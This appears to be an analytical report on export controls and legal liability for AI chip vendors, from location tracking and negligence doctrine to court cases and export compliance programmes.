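Foreign customers may also object to Washington knowing where their chips are. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. A government in the Gulf or Europe could raise the same worry with more justification, especially if its defence ministry uses the data centre, and it might turn to Huawei. Supporters of the bill can answer that the tool would only have to confirm the country a chip is in, which the export paperwork already names, and that Nvidia now imposes its own tracking on some foreign cloud companies. If the law required tracking from every American vendor, AMD could not win customers by offering untracked chips.

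The harder part of the trust objection is that customers may fear a location check in 2027 will become a shut-off switch in 2030, because the original bill also told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study further security mechanisms. Congress could address that fear by writing a ban on remote shut-off into the bill.

Whatever its final text, the requirement would apply only to chips exported after it takes effect. Hundreds of thousands of chips are probably already in China, and their owners are unlikely to install an update that reports the chips' location.

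## Assessing liability to people who are harmed

Some chips will get past every check, and some models will hurt people even though nobody broke an export rule. A person hurt either way may want to sue the vendor, which is usually richer than the developer or the smuggler and easier to bring before an American court.

Under current American law, people harmed by a chip vendor's customers will usually lose if they sue the vendor, because it owes them no general duty of care. Selling a chip almost never creates such a duty. Technical support sometimes can create one, mainly when an engineer takes on work meant to keep other people safe or builds a faulty part into the customer's product. A vendor that knowingly helps a customer do wrong may be liable even without a duty of care.

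### What a stranger has to prove

Negligence is mostly judge-made state law, so the details differ between Texas and California. In every state the claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A judge normally decides whether a duty exists before a jury considers how the vendor behaved. In *Greater Houston Transportation v. Phillips* (1990), the Texas Supreme Court weighed the likelihood and foreseeability of the injury against the usefulness of the conduct and the burden of preventing harm. When a third party caused the injury, judges usually start from section 315 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's nonbinding but often followed summary of judge-made law. Under section 315, nobody has a duty to control another person's conduct unless a special relationship exists, such as a prison's with its inmates. A vendor can withdraw its engineer or refuse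 to sell, but it can't give orders to a customer's staff.

Breach means failing to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) is a rough guide. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose, hypothetically, that checking a customer costs $3,000 in staff time and would prevent a $40 million injury in one of every 20,000 cases. The expected loss without the check is $2,000, less than the check costs, so skipping it is not careless. If a red flag raises the probability to one in 1,000, the expected loss rises to $40,000, and skipping the check is plainly careless.

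Causation is harder to prove. The claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the vendor's carelessness, and that the connection is close enough for the law to recognise. This is especially difficult with technical support, which often makes a model cheaper or faster to build but is not essential to building it. If an engineer's help cuts a training run from 85 days to 57 and the model injures someone two years later, the developer would probably have had the same model by then without that help.

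Another person's deliberate crime also tends to break the chain of causation. Under sections 448 and 449 of the Restatement, it does not if the defendant should have realised that it was giving someone an opportunity to commit that kind of crime, or if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A vendor that ships to a buyer it suspects of working for a missile factory would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen its chips being used in a missile.

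In negligence law, damage normally means physical injury or harm to property. A job applicant rejected by a badly tuned hiring model has lost money and perhaps suffered discrimination, but negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial loss. The applicant would do better to sue the employer or the model's maker under discrimination law.

Export law doesn't fill these gaps, because Congress left enforcement to the government and gave victims no right to sue. A claimant can argue that breaking an export rule is careless in itself, a doctrine called *negligence per se*. But courts generally accept that argument only if the rule exists to protect people like the claimant, and export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy. A claimant has a better chance using BIS's guidance as evidence of what a careful vendor does, though the vendor can point out that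 BIS's general guidance doesn't require it to verify a customer's answers until a red flag appears.

### When technical support creates a duty

Suppose a start-up in Ohio sells hospitals a model that recommends doses of a blood thinner. The model answers too slowly, so an engineer at the chip vendor rewrites its kernels to use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The new kernels make large rounding errors for very light patients, and one such patient receives a dangerous dose.

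Under section 324A of the Restatement, a company that takes on a service for someone else, paid or free, must perform it with reasonable care if it should recognise that the service is necessary for other people's safety. If it is careless, it is liable for the resulting physical harm when its carelessness increased the risk, when it had taken over a duty its client owed the victim, or when the harm happened because someone relied on the service.

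Selling a chip is not such a service. Speeding up the kernels probably isn't either, because the start-up wanted speed and remained responsible for checking the doses. But if the engineer agrees to confirm that the doses have not changed, the vendor has taken on a task that protects patients. If the start-up skips its own test as a result, it has relied on the vendor.

The Texas Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Torrington v. Stutzman* (2000), a suit over a fatal military helicopter crash. The claimants said that Torrington, a bearing company, had taken on the job of finding suspect bearings and had not done it properly. The court ordered a new trial because the jury had not decided the facts needed to show that Torrington had taken on the job. What a vendor agreed to do therefore matters a great deal, so its engineers should write it down. A record such as "We compared 2,000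 doses, none for patients under 40 kilograms" is far more informative to the hospital than "accuracy unaffected", and it limits what the vendor has promised.

Section 390 covers *negligent entrustment*, which means supplying a movable object to someone whom the supplier has reason to think will use it dangerously. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother called a Missouri gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one, and she killed her father with it that day. The Missouri Supreme Court let the mother's negligent entrustment claim go ahead. A chip vendor that receives an equally specific warning about a buyer would have a weak defense against a similar claim, although some states do not apply the rule to sales.

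Section 390 covers supplying objects, so it does not fit an engineer's work tuning code well. A claimant could argue that the patched software is an object, but it is uncertain whether courts would agree. Support matters more as evidence of what the vendor had reason to know, because an engineer who has worked in a customer's code for a month has far more reason to know what the customer intends than a distributor who only ships the hardware.

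Vendors get their strongest protection from the rule on components. Under Section 5 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the maker of a sound component is not liable just because somebody built a dangerous product with it. The maker is liable if a defect in the component causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration makes the product defective in a way that causes the harm. The Institute's commentary adds that giving technical advice about a component is not, by itself, substantial participation.

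This comment covers most debugging and most work on a customer's training code. It would not cover an engineer who chose how the dosing model rounds its answers, because that is a decision about the finished product. The rewritten kernels are themselves components, so if they calculate wrongly, the patient can claim that the vendor supplied a defective part.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. For products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and makes the maker of a defective component liable without proof of carelessness. A component can be software or a related digital service. A vendor's kernels that run inside a hospital model could easily qualify, but a library that the developer used only during training is a doubtful case because the hospital does not receive it.

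### Helping somebody else do wrong

A person can also be liable for *aiding and abetting*, which means knowingly giving substantial help to somebody who commits a wrong. The helper need not have owed the victim a duty of care. States vary in how far they accept these claims, and the Texas Supreme Court has said it has never decided whether Texas recognizes them.

The leading modern discussion is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman murdered 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and the family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American statute that lets victims of certain terrorist attacks sue those who knowingly provide substantial assistance. The companies knew that Islamic State members used their platforms, and their software recommended the group's videos to users. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that liability required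 conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, whereas the companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user and had no particular connection with the attack.

The Court built on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a court held a woman liable for a murder that the man she lived with committed during a burglary. She had kept the burglar's accounts but had not known of the murder. Judges weigh six factors from that case, and the results differ greatly between an ordinary chip sale and close support of a known wrong.

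| Factor | Chips sold through a distributor | Months spent tuning a system that the engineer knows will pick dissidents for arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Serious, but the vendor's product was not made for it | Serious, and the help goes directly to it |
| Amount of help | General, and available elsewhere | Specific, and perhaps hard to replace |
| Presence | None | Often connected while the system runs |
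| Relationship | None with the wrongdoer | A close working relationship |
| State of mind | At most a suspicion that some buyers misuse chips | Knowledge of this customer's purpose |
| Duration | One sale | Months |

The Court left room for cases in which a company provides routine services in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would itself be culpable. Custom engineering is much less routine than providing a social media account. The statute is also narrow, because it protects US nationals and applies to attacks by groups that the State Department has designated as terrorist organisations, which excludes most armies. Iran's Revolutionary Guard is designated, so an American injured by one of its drones could sue under the statute, unlike most victims of foreign armies.

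In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some of their guns reached drug cartels through dealers and refused to tighten their distribution. A federal law shields gun makers from most such suits but has an exception for knowing violations of gun laws, so Mexico had to allege that the makers aided the dealers' crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously held that it had not done so, because it had not identified particular criminal sales that the makers assisted, and because failing to police independent dealers did not amount to joining in their crimes.

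Chip vendors have no such shield, but the reasoning would still help them. Nvidia's knowledge that smugglers obtain some of its chips is no more specific than what the gun makers knew. The reasoning would help a vendor less once it suspects a particular customer. If the vendor puts a buyer on its no-sell list for suspected diversion and an engineer keeps repairing that buyer's servers, a victim can point to specific help the vendor gave a customer it already suspected.

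### The Cisco case

The allegations in the Cisco litigation come closest to tailored technical support. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement that the government banned in 1999, sued Cisco, an American networking company, in 2011 over the "Golden Shield" surveillance system. They said that the Chinese authorities lacked the skills to build it and that Cisco won the work by promising to adapt its technology to the campaign against Falun Gong. Cisco's engineers in San Jose then allegedly helped the system identify believers from their patterns of internet use, and kept supporting and expanding it. The authorities allegedly used the results to find, arrest and torture people. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise products to facilitate repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*.

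No jury heard this evidence. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, decided on 23 June 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over breaches of international law. They reasoned that only Congress can create a right to sue, and that judging foreign governments' conduct interferes with diplomacy. Without a claim for the main wrong, there can be none for aiding it. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, does not reach those who merely help. Only Justice Sotomayor dissented on that point.

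Victims can therefore no longer base these two claims on help like Cisco's, however closely a company tailored it. But the justices did not approve the conduct or decide whether Cisco had helped the torturers. They also did not decide whether knowledge is enough or the helper must share the wrongdoer's purpose, a question Cisco had asked them to review. The opinion concerns two federal statutes, so it does not stop a foreign victim from suing an American vendor for negligence under state law.

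### Cox and the meaning of "tailored"

Copyright has its own version of aiding and abetting, called *contributory infringement*. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, after sending it more than 160,000 notices of piracy by its subscribers. Cox kept most of the accounts open, and in 2019 a jury ordered it to pay $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service "tailored to that infringement". Internet access has substantial lawful uses, so Cox had done neither.

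All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Thomas wrote for only seven (Patently-O, *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the judgment. She relied on ordinary aiding-and-abetting law, which leaves more room for claims that fit neither of the majority's categories. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* predicts that the decision will affect generative AI services as well as internet providers.

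*Cox* concerns services tailored to infringement, whereas a chip vendor's engineers nearly always tailor their support to the customer. Speeding up one laboratory's training run is tailored only to the customer, because the same kernels work equally well on licensed and pirated books. A tool that collects pirated books is tailored to infringement, even if the vendor gives it to every customer.

### Chips found in Russian weapons

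Five lawsuits filed in Texas by Ukrainian civilians are the most direct test so far of whether chip companies owe strangers a duty of care. In December 2025, people injured by Russian missiles and drones, and the families of people killed by them, sued Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. The suits concern general-purpose microchips, processors and programmable devices, not the chips that train large models. According to The Texas Lawbook, the plaintiffs allege that the companies had notice from official warnings, forensic investigations and press reports of where their products were going, and breached their duties of care by failing to take reasonable measures against diversion.

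The companies denied responsibility for foreign military operations they did not plan or carry out. They argued that hundreds of manufacturers make such parts, that Russia bought many of them lawfully before the 2022 sanctions, and that the plaintiffs had not said which part was in which missile. The plaintiffs replied that negligence law has always covered foreseeable harm to foreseeable victims, and compared the chip makers to opioid suppliers who ignored warning signs about their customers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *"Криваві чипи" в ракетах РФ*, which relayed reporting by The Dallas Morning News.

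The opioid comparison is partly apt, since federal rules also required drug distributors to look into suspicious orders. But the distributors paid most of the money under settlements, which set no precedent. Many of the claimants were also American governments recovering the cost of addiction within their own borders, whereas the Ukrainians were injured in a foreign army's deliberate attack.

At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how anyone would know what ordinary care is for a chip company. The plaintiffs' lawyer answered "Expert testimony and common sense", and relied on the export rules about knowing customers and looking for red flags, as Curriden (2026) reported in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*. This is the obvious way to use BIS's guidance in a negligence suit. The companies argued that federal export law displaces state claims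 altogether.

The judge rejected the companies' argument on that point but dismissed the suits anyway on 1 July. Curriden's *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation* reports that the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries, without which the harm would not have occurred. The judge let them try again (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*), and in August the companies asked him to dismiss the new version too. Brewer's *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes* reports that at a hearing on 6 November he seemed reluctant to accept that chip makers had a duty to keep their parts out of Russian missiles, and asked what duty Texas law imposes. So the plaintiffs may now lose on duty before anyone tests their evidence on causation.

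The most important allegation may be one that Mikal Watts, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, made in February. According to The Texas Lawbook, he said the federal government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices did not comply with export law, but he gave no details. A warning about particular sales would be much stronger evidence than general news that Russia uses Western chips.

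A newer suit, filed in August 2026, makes a broader claim. Ukrainian civilians sued Ubiquiti, a New York networking company, over radio equipment that Russian forces allegedly use to coordinate drone attacks. The Legal 500's *Corporate Human Rights Liability In U.S. Courts* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs allege the company's radio bridges became part of the communications network behind the attacks, without tying a specific device to a specific injury. Someone suing over an AI model would probably have to argue in the same way, because the chips used to train it would not be at the scene of the harm. That argument would be difficult to make under the standard Judge Fitzwater applied in July.

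The Legal 500 also describes an earlier suit over bulldozers that the Israeli military used to demolish homes. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the suit's dismissal because the US government had paid for the bulldozers, which made the dispute a political question. A vendor could try a similar defence for H200s that BIS licensed for China, but the government is less involved when it permits a sale than when it pays for one.

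### A victim of a weapon that used diverted chips

Suppose a vendor sold 2,000 chips to a shell company in Malaysia. The chips then reached a Chinese weapons developer, which trained a targeting model on them, and a missile guided by that model injured a Filipino fisherman.

The fisherman has no claim under export law, and after *Cisco* he cannot ask a court to create one under the Alien Tort Statute. To sue for negligence, he would have to persuade a judge that the vendor owed him a duty even though it had never heard of him and did not control the developer. A breach might be easier to prove. If the shell company gave a law office as its address and could not show that it had a data centre, his lawyers could cite BIS's list as a description of what a careful vendor would have noticed.

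He would probably fail to prove causation. He would need evidence that this model guided this missile, that the developer trained the model on these chips, and that the developer could not have used others. The third point is especially difficult to prove because Chinese developers can rent chips, buy domestic ones or go to another smuggler. Causation would be easier to prove if the vendor's chip were inside the weapon. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding an Nvidia Jetson module, a small computer for robots, in a Russian drone. Investigators could use a serial number on such a module to trace a particular sale, but the claimant would still have to show that the vendor had been careless in making that sale.

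Technical support could strengthen the fisherman's case if an engineer recognised the diverted servers, learnt that the model selected targets and went on tuning it. The vendor would then have known about the wrong and contributed directly to it, so the fisherman's lawyers would plead aiding and abetting as well as negligence. They would still have to show that the engineer's work made a difference, which might be possible if the model had been too slow to run on the missile before the engineer compressed it.

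### A patient harmed by a supported start-up's model

The patient who received the wrong dose has a much better claim. Nobody committed a crime between the engineer's work and the injury, the vendor knew the kernels were for a hospital product, and lawyers can rerun the old and new kernels on the patient's data to see whether the change caused the overdose.

If the kernels calculated wrongly, the patient can sue over a defective component. If the vendor had agreed to check the doses, the patient can also rely on section 324A. If the kernels did exactly what the start-up ordered and the start-up failed to test the result, the vendor would usually have a good defence, because the fault lay in how the start-up used a component that wasn't defective. A vendor that had only sold or rented out the chips would have a very strong defence.

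Limits in the support agreement don't bind the patient, who never signed it. A $100 cap in Nvidia's terms may stop the start-up from recovering its own losses but would not reduce the patient's damages. The vendor could ask the start-up to reimburse it, but a young company that has just injured a patient may have no money left.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Google had employed Character Technologies' founders, licensed its technology and supplied it with computing infrastructure. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss claims that Google was liable as a component maker and for aiding and abetting. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

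Google's alleged role went well beyond a chip vendor's, because it was accused of being involved in the design of the underlying model and of knowing the dangers. The case is still a warning for vendors that invest in start-ups, run their computing and design models with them, because a judge may consider all of these ties together. A vendor that is only one of several chip suppliers can much more easily explain why it should not be a defendant.

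### An author whose books a customer copied

Authors who own the copyright in their books do not need to prove a duty of care. Anyone who copies a protected book without permission infringes unless an exception applies. The hard part is showing that the vendor is liable for its customers' copying.

In March 2024 Abdi Nazemian and two other novelists sued Nvidia in California, claiming that it had directly copied their work by training its own models on Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books. In January 2026 the plaintiffs added a claim that Nvidia had helped its customers copy, alleging that it gave corporate customers scripts that automatically downloaded the Pile, a large public training set that included Books3. The Supreme Court decided *Cox* two months later, so anyone relying on the complaint should first check how the California court has since treated the added claim.

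After *Cox*, the authors could not hold Nvidia liable for copyright infringement merely by proving that it sold chips to companies it knew were training on pirated books. Chips have many lawful uses, and so does an engineer's work to make a training run faster.

Liability for the scripts is less clear. Books3 made up only about an eighth of the Pile, which also contained web pages, scientific papers and computer code, so Nvidia can argue that the scripts served an ordinary research purpose. The authors can reply that any customer who used a script to download the whole set also copied the pirated books. The outcome depends largely on whether a court judges the Pile as a whole or only the part that holds the books. The authors have the better argument if Nvidia could easily have left Books3 out. Their argument would be much stronger against a script that downloaded only from a pirate library.

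A customer must also have infringed copyright. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book. On that reasoning, a vendor that helps a customer download pirated books faces more risk than one that helps with training. A vendor's engineers should not write or repair tools for fetching data unless they know where the data comes from.

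### Whether courts should recognise a wider duty

Victims have few other options. BIS can punish a vendor for breaking export rules, but any fine goes to the government, and a shareholder suit compensates investors. Foreign victims can rarely sue a foreign army successfully. After *Cisco*, it is also hard for them to hold an American company liable for helping with repression, even when its engineers allegedly did the work in California. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling*, whose author had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, argues that the decision clears the way for American technology companies to aid repression abroad.

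Judges have also created duties of this kind. In *El Chico v. Poole* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that a bar must not serve a customer whom it knows or should know to be drunk, because drunk customers may injure other people on the road. The bar doesn't control the driver, and driving drunk is a crime, but the bar can see the customer's condition and stop serving. A vendor's engineer who sees that a laboratory is building a targeting system is in much the same position.

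Opponents of a wider duty have a good argument where the vendor only sells chips. A barman sees the customer, but a chip may pass through four companies and two countries before anybody misuses it. Nobody could estimate Nvidia's liability for everything that the millions of programmers who use its tools might do. Vendors would respond by refusing start-ups that could not provide insurance and assigning their engineers to large laboratories instead. Courts would also have to decide which foreign armies' attacks were wrongful, which they are badly placed to do. Even in the bar cases, the Texas legislature replaced the judges' rule that same year with a narrower one that requires obvious intoxication.

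These objections are much weaker for hands-on support, because the vendor chooses each customer, sends a named engineer and can stop at any time. A court could confine the duty to physical harm, to customers the vendor actively helps, and to dangers its staff actually learnt about. The duty would then not cover manuals, free libraries or ordinary sales. It would add only modestly to existing law, because a vendor that continues to help after learning of such a danger is already close to aiding and abetting. The main change would be that victims no longer had to prove that the vendor culpably participated in the wrong.

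However, if a vendor's duty depended on what its engineers learned, the vendor would have a reason to tell them not to look. Courts could avoid this by borrowing export law's definition of knowledge, under which deliberately avoiding the facts is no excuse. Vendors would still not have to investigate customers they had no reason to worry about.

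## Running a compliance programme and answering for its failures

A vendor needs a reliable way to act on what its staff find out. Super Micro and Nvidia both had staff who checked customers, but their chips allegedly still reached China. Screening software does little good if the engineer who notices a problem has nobody to tell, or if a sales executive can overrule the person who stops a shipment.

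### Who approves support, and who can stop it

BIS has long advised exporters to build a compliance programme from eight elements: management commitment, risk assessment, licensing, record-keeping, training, audits, a way to handle violations, and a written manual. That advice leaves each company to decide who has the final say when sales and compliance staff disagree.

| Decision | Who makes it | What sends it higher |
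|---|---|---|
| Enrol a start-up in free courses | Programme staff, after recording its parent company | The start-up asks for an engineer |
| Assign an engineer to a customer's code | The support manager, once compliance has confirmed the owner, the chips' location and the model's use | An unexplained red flag, or training for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau |
| Support such a company, or design a model jointly with any customer | An export lawyer | A credible report of military or intelligence use |
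| Stop work or hold a shipment | Any engineer, salesperson or compliance officer | Nothing, because the hold takes effect at once |
| Lift a hold | A compliance officer, who records the new fact that justifies it | Sales disputes a refusal |
| Settle a dispute over a hold | The chief compliance officer | The chief executive objects, and a board committee decides |

Stopping a shipment should be easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary hold delays a customer by a few days, but a vendor can rarely recover chips that it shipped wrongly. Requiring a new fact before anyone lifts a hold would at least let investigators see who accepted forged documents, such as the false leases that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, though it would not stop the forgeries from working.

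Staff should share one record for each ultimate parent company and each serial number, because a customer can easily change an account name. Sales staff enter the owners, the investment team enters shareholders, and engineers enter any location or tenant they come across. Compliance staff see all of it. Salespeople need to see only whether the customer is clear or on hold, because they don't need a developer's technical secrets and might warn a customer they like.

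Employees also have to know what to report. Nvidia trains its staff in trade compliance when they join and then every two years, according to its code of conduct. An engineer who took the course in December 2024 would not have been retrained before BIS published its AI chip guidance, its H200 policy and its remote access rule. A short briefing after each change, with examples of log entries to report, would serve engineers better.

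An auditor should test whether reports reach the right person as well as whether the forms are complete. One way is to plant 20 invented support tickets, each with a log entry showing a chip in the wrong country, and count how many reach compliance within a day. The auditor should also read the file on every hold that staff lifted that year and look for answers that are the same in every file. An auditor could have found the identical "low" risk ratings in Nvidia's and AMD's China applications by sorting one column of a spreadsheet.

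### What a violation can cost

US export law provides three main penalties.

| Penalty | When it applies | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | Any violation, usually without proof of intent | Twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum per violation, whichever is greater; the fixed sum was about $374,000 in 2025 and normally rises with inflation |
| Criminal punishment | Wilful violations | $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison |
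| Loss of export privileges | BIS issues a denial order, which it can do before a case is over if a violation is imminent | Up to ten years after a conviction; temporary orders last up to 180 days, and BIS can renew them |

Fines alone may not deter a vendor that simply weighs the odds. Suppose it keeps 70 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit, and makes an unlawful sale worth V. If p is the chance that BIS catches it and imposes the maximum fine, the vendor breaks even when

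0.7V = p × 2V, so p = 0.35

An illegal sale is profitable on average if the chance of detection is below 35%, and Epoch AI's middle estimate is that only about a quarter of chip smuggling is detected. Prison for individuals and the loss of export privileges therefore matter more than fines. A denial order, which removes those privileges, would ruin a small server company. An order against Nvidia would stop it from sending chip designs to its manufacturers in Taiwan, but it would damage American AI companies so much that BIS would hesitate to issue one.

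A company that finds its own violation can reduce the penalty through *voluntary self-disclosure*. It sends BIS an initial notice as soon as possible and a full account within 180 days. Senior management must authorise the disclosure, and BIS must receive it before the government learns the same facts elsewhere. The EAR generally do not require a company to report its own past violations, although a licence condition or certificate may. But under BIS's penalty guidelines, as revised in September 2024, deliberately not disclosing a significant violation counts against the company. BIS has generally closed disclosures of minor violations with a warning or no action.

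The Justice Department's National Security Division handles criminal cases and has its own disclosure policy, which it revised in March 2024. A company that discloses to the division, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can normally expect to avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating factors. A company that discloses only to BIS does not qualify for this treatment.

### An engineer finds chips in the wrong country

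Suppose a vendor has sold 64 eight-chip servers to a Polish-owned cloud company, which declared they would all run in Warsaw. The vendor delivered 48 in March and 16 in August, and another 32 will leave its warehouse on Wednesday.

At 10:00 on a Monday in October, a support engineer is investigating memory errors on one of the servers. Its clock is set to Almaty time, and its internet address belongs to a provider in Kazakhstan. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an administrator in Almaty who manages machines in Warsaw through a local connection. The engineer doesn't have to decide whether there is one, and instead stops the repair, saves the log and sends compliance two sentences about what it shows.

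At 10:30 the compliance officer on duty matches the serial number to the March delivery and places a hold on the customer, its affiliates and all 64 serial numbers. The hold blocks spare parts, paid software, engineers' log-ins and Wednesday's shipment. The support desk tells the customer only that it is reviewing the ticket. By 14:00 an export lawyer has taken charge and told everyone involved to keep their messages. The lawyer leaves the account's sales manager out of the inquiry because the manager earns commission on the 32 servers.

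On Tuesday the lawyer searches old tickets and finds that in June another engineer wrote "site looks like Almaty, not Warsaw?" and closed the ticket. Since then, engineers have repaired the customer's servers three times and the vendor has shipped 16 more. BIS could date the vendor's knowledge from June.

On Wednesday the 32 servers stay in the warehouse, and the vendor sends the customer written questions. It also asks to run a timed location check, which the customer allows on Friday. Sixteen servers answer a test machine in Warsaw within two milliseconds, so they are within 200 kilometres of it. The other 48 take about 70 milliseconds to answer Warsaw, which could just mean a poor connection. But they answer a test machine in Almaty within two milliseconds, so they are in Kazakhstan or neighbouring Kyrgyzstan. Exporting the vendor's chips to either country requires a licence.

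The customer replies the following Tuesday that it opened a site in Almaty to serve a Kazakh bank and moved the servers there, believing it could move its own machines freely. It offers to truck them back by the weekend. The lawyer should advise it to ask BIS first, because General Prohibition 10 also bars people from transporting an item once they know of a violation connected with it, and moving the servers would disturb the evidence.

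On Wednesday, ten days into the case, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and an outside lawyer meet to decide whether to disclose. The customer is responsible for moving the first servers. The vendor's own exposure comes from the repairs and the August shipment, which was worth $4.8 million at an assumed $300,000 per server. BIS's guidelines base the starting point for a fine on whether the company disclosed and whether BIS considers the case egregious.

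| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor discloses | Up to $2.4 million | Up to $4.8 million |
| Vendor does not disclose | Up to $4.8 million | Up to $9.6 million |

The vendor should send BIS the initial notice that day. Two engineers, the customer and probably the bank already know where the servers are, so the vendor has little control over whether BIS hears of it. Deciding to conceal the facts would also make BIS more likely to find the case egregious. These reasons outweigh the risks of disclosure, even though BIS may never find out otherwise, could go on to examine other sales, and shareholders' lawyers may use the account later. If the inquiry suggests that somebody hid the June ticket on purpose, the vendor should also go to the Justice Department.

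If all 64 servers had responded from Warsaw, the compliance officer would have recorded that result and lifted the hold on Friday. The customer would have received its new servers two days late.

### Cadence and Applied Materials

Cadence, the chip-design software company, had a Chinese customer called the Central South CAD Center, an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that BIS put on the Entity List in February 2015. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, some of Cadence's staff in China had information that the two shared personnel and that equipment for the centre was on the university's campus. In May 2015 one of them warned colleagues by email to be careful about the name because the subject was "too sensitive". The customer database gave the address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, though the campus has a 54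 Deya Road.

Cadence made 56 sales and loans to the customer, worth about $45.3 million, before its American lawyers noticed the connection in September 2020. They found it only because a rule change had prompted them to check customers more thoroughly. For five years, the only employees who knew had reason to protect what they called a "key account".

The lawyers stopped dealings with the customer, but Cadence then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts and products to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with the customer. BIS charged Cadence under General Prohibition 10 for transferring software and technology that it had reason to know had been exported unlawfully. A vendor's hold should therefore cover the products as well as the customer's name. Gaps in Cadence's systems also let Huawei and two other companies download software after BIS had listed them, although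 most of it would not run without licence keys that they never received. A chip vendor's support portal could have the same gap.

BIS fined Cadence $95 million and the Justice Department fined it $118 million, but both suspended part of the amount, so the total came to just over $140 million (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Cadence pleaded guilty, in the first corporate plea that the Justice Department coordinated with BIS after revising its disclosure policy (DLA Piper, 2025). The company received only a 20% reduction because it had not cooperated fully, according to GRC Report's *Cadence to Pay Over $140 Million & Plead Guilty*.

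Compliance staff at Applied Materials, which makes chip factory equipment, helped plan shipments to China through South Korea. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how the company's Global Trade Group began discussing the route in spring 2020, in case BIS restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The company would partly build its ion implanters (machines that add impurities to silicon) in Massachusetts, then finish them in South Korea before shipping them to China. On 25 September 2020, BIS told the company by letter that it needed a licence for SMIC. The next day, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

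Applied Materials had a serious compliance programme and had applied for more than 1,100 licences. It applied for licences to ship implanters to SMIC directly from Massachusetts while it was sending them through Korea without a licence. BIS charged the company over 54 shipments and two attempted shipments, worth about $126 million, and imposed the maximum fine of $252 million. The fine is the second-highest in BIS's history, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The company must audit its programme, and BIS reports that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work there.

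TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their inquiries without action, possibly because Applied Materials openly discussed its plan inside the company, while Cadence's employees disguised a customer. BIS charged Applied Materials under provisions that do not require knowledge, so a sincere belief that the Korean route was lawful would have been no defence. The people who design a way around a licence requirement should not also decide whether it is lawful. Applied Materials could have asked an outside lawyer or BIS to review the route.

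### Whether anyone has punished support alone

No public BIS penalty against a chip supplier appears to rest on technical support alone. All 61 charges against Cadence concern hardware, software or technology, and all 56 against Applied Materials concern equipment. In the Cadence order, BIS quoted General Prohibition 10's ban on servicing but applied the rule to a transfer of products.

US prosecutors have used other laws against people who provided advice or labour. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, received a prison sentence of more than five years in 2022 for breaking US sanctions by giving a talk on cryptocurrency in North Korea. In 2021 three former US intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million for providing hacking services to a company in the United Arab Emirates without a State Department licence. All four were individuals who knew whom they were helping,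 so neither case shows how BIS would treat a vendor's engineer who debugs a laboratory's code.

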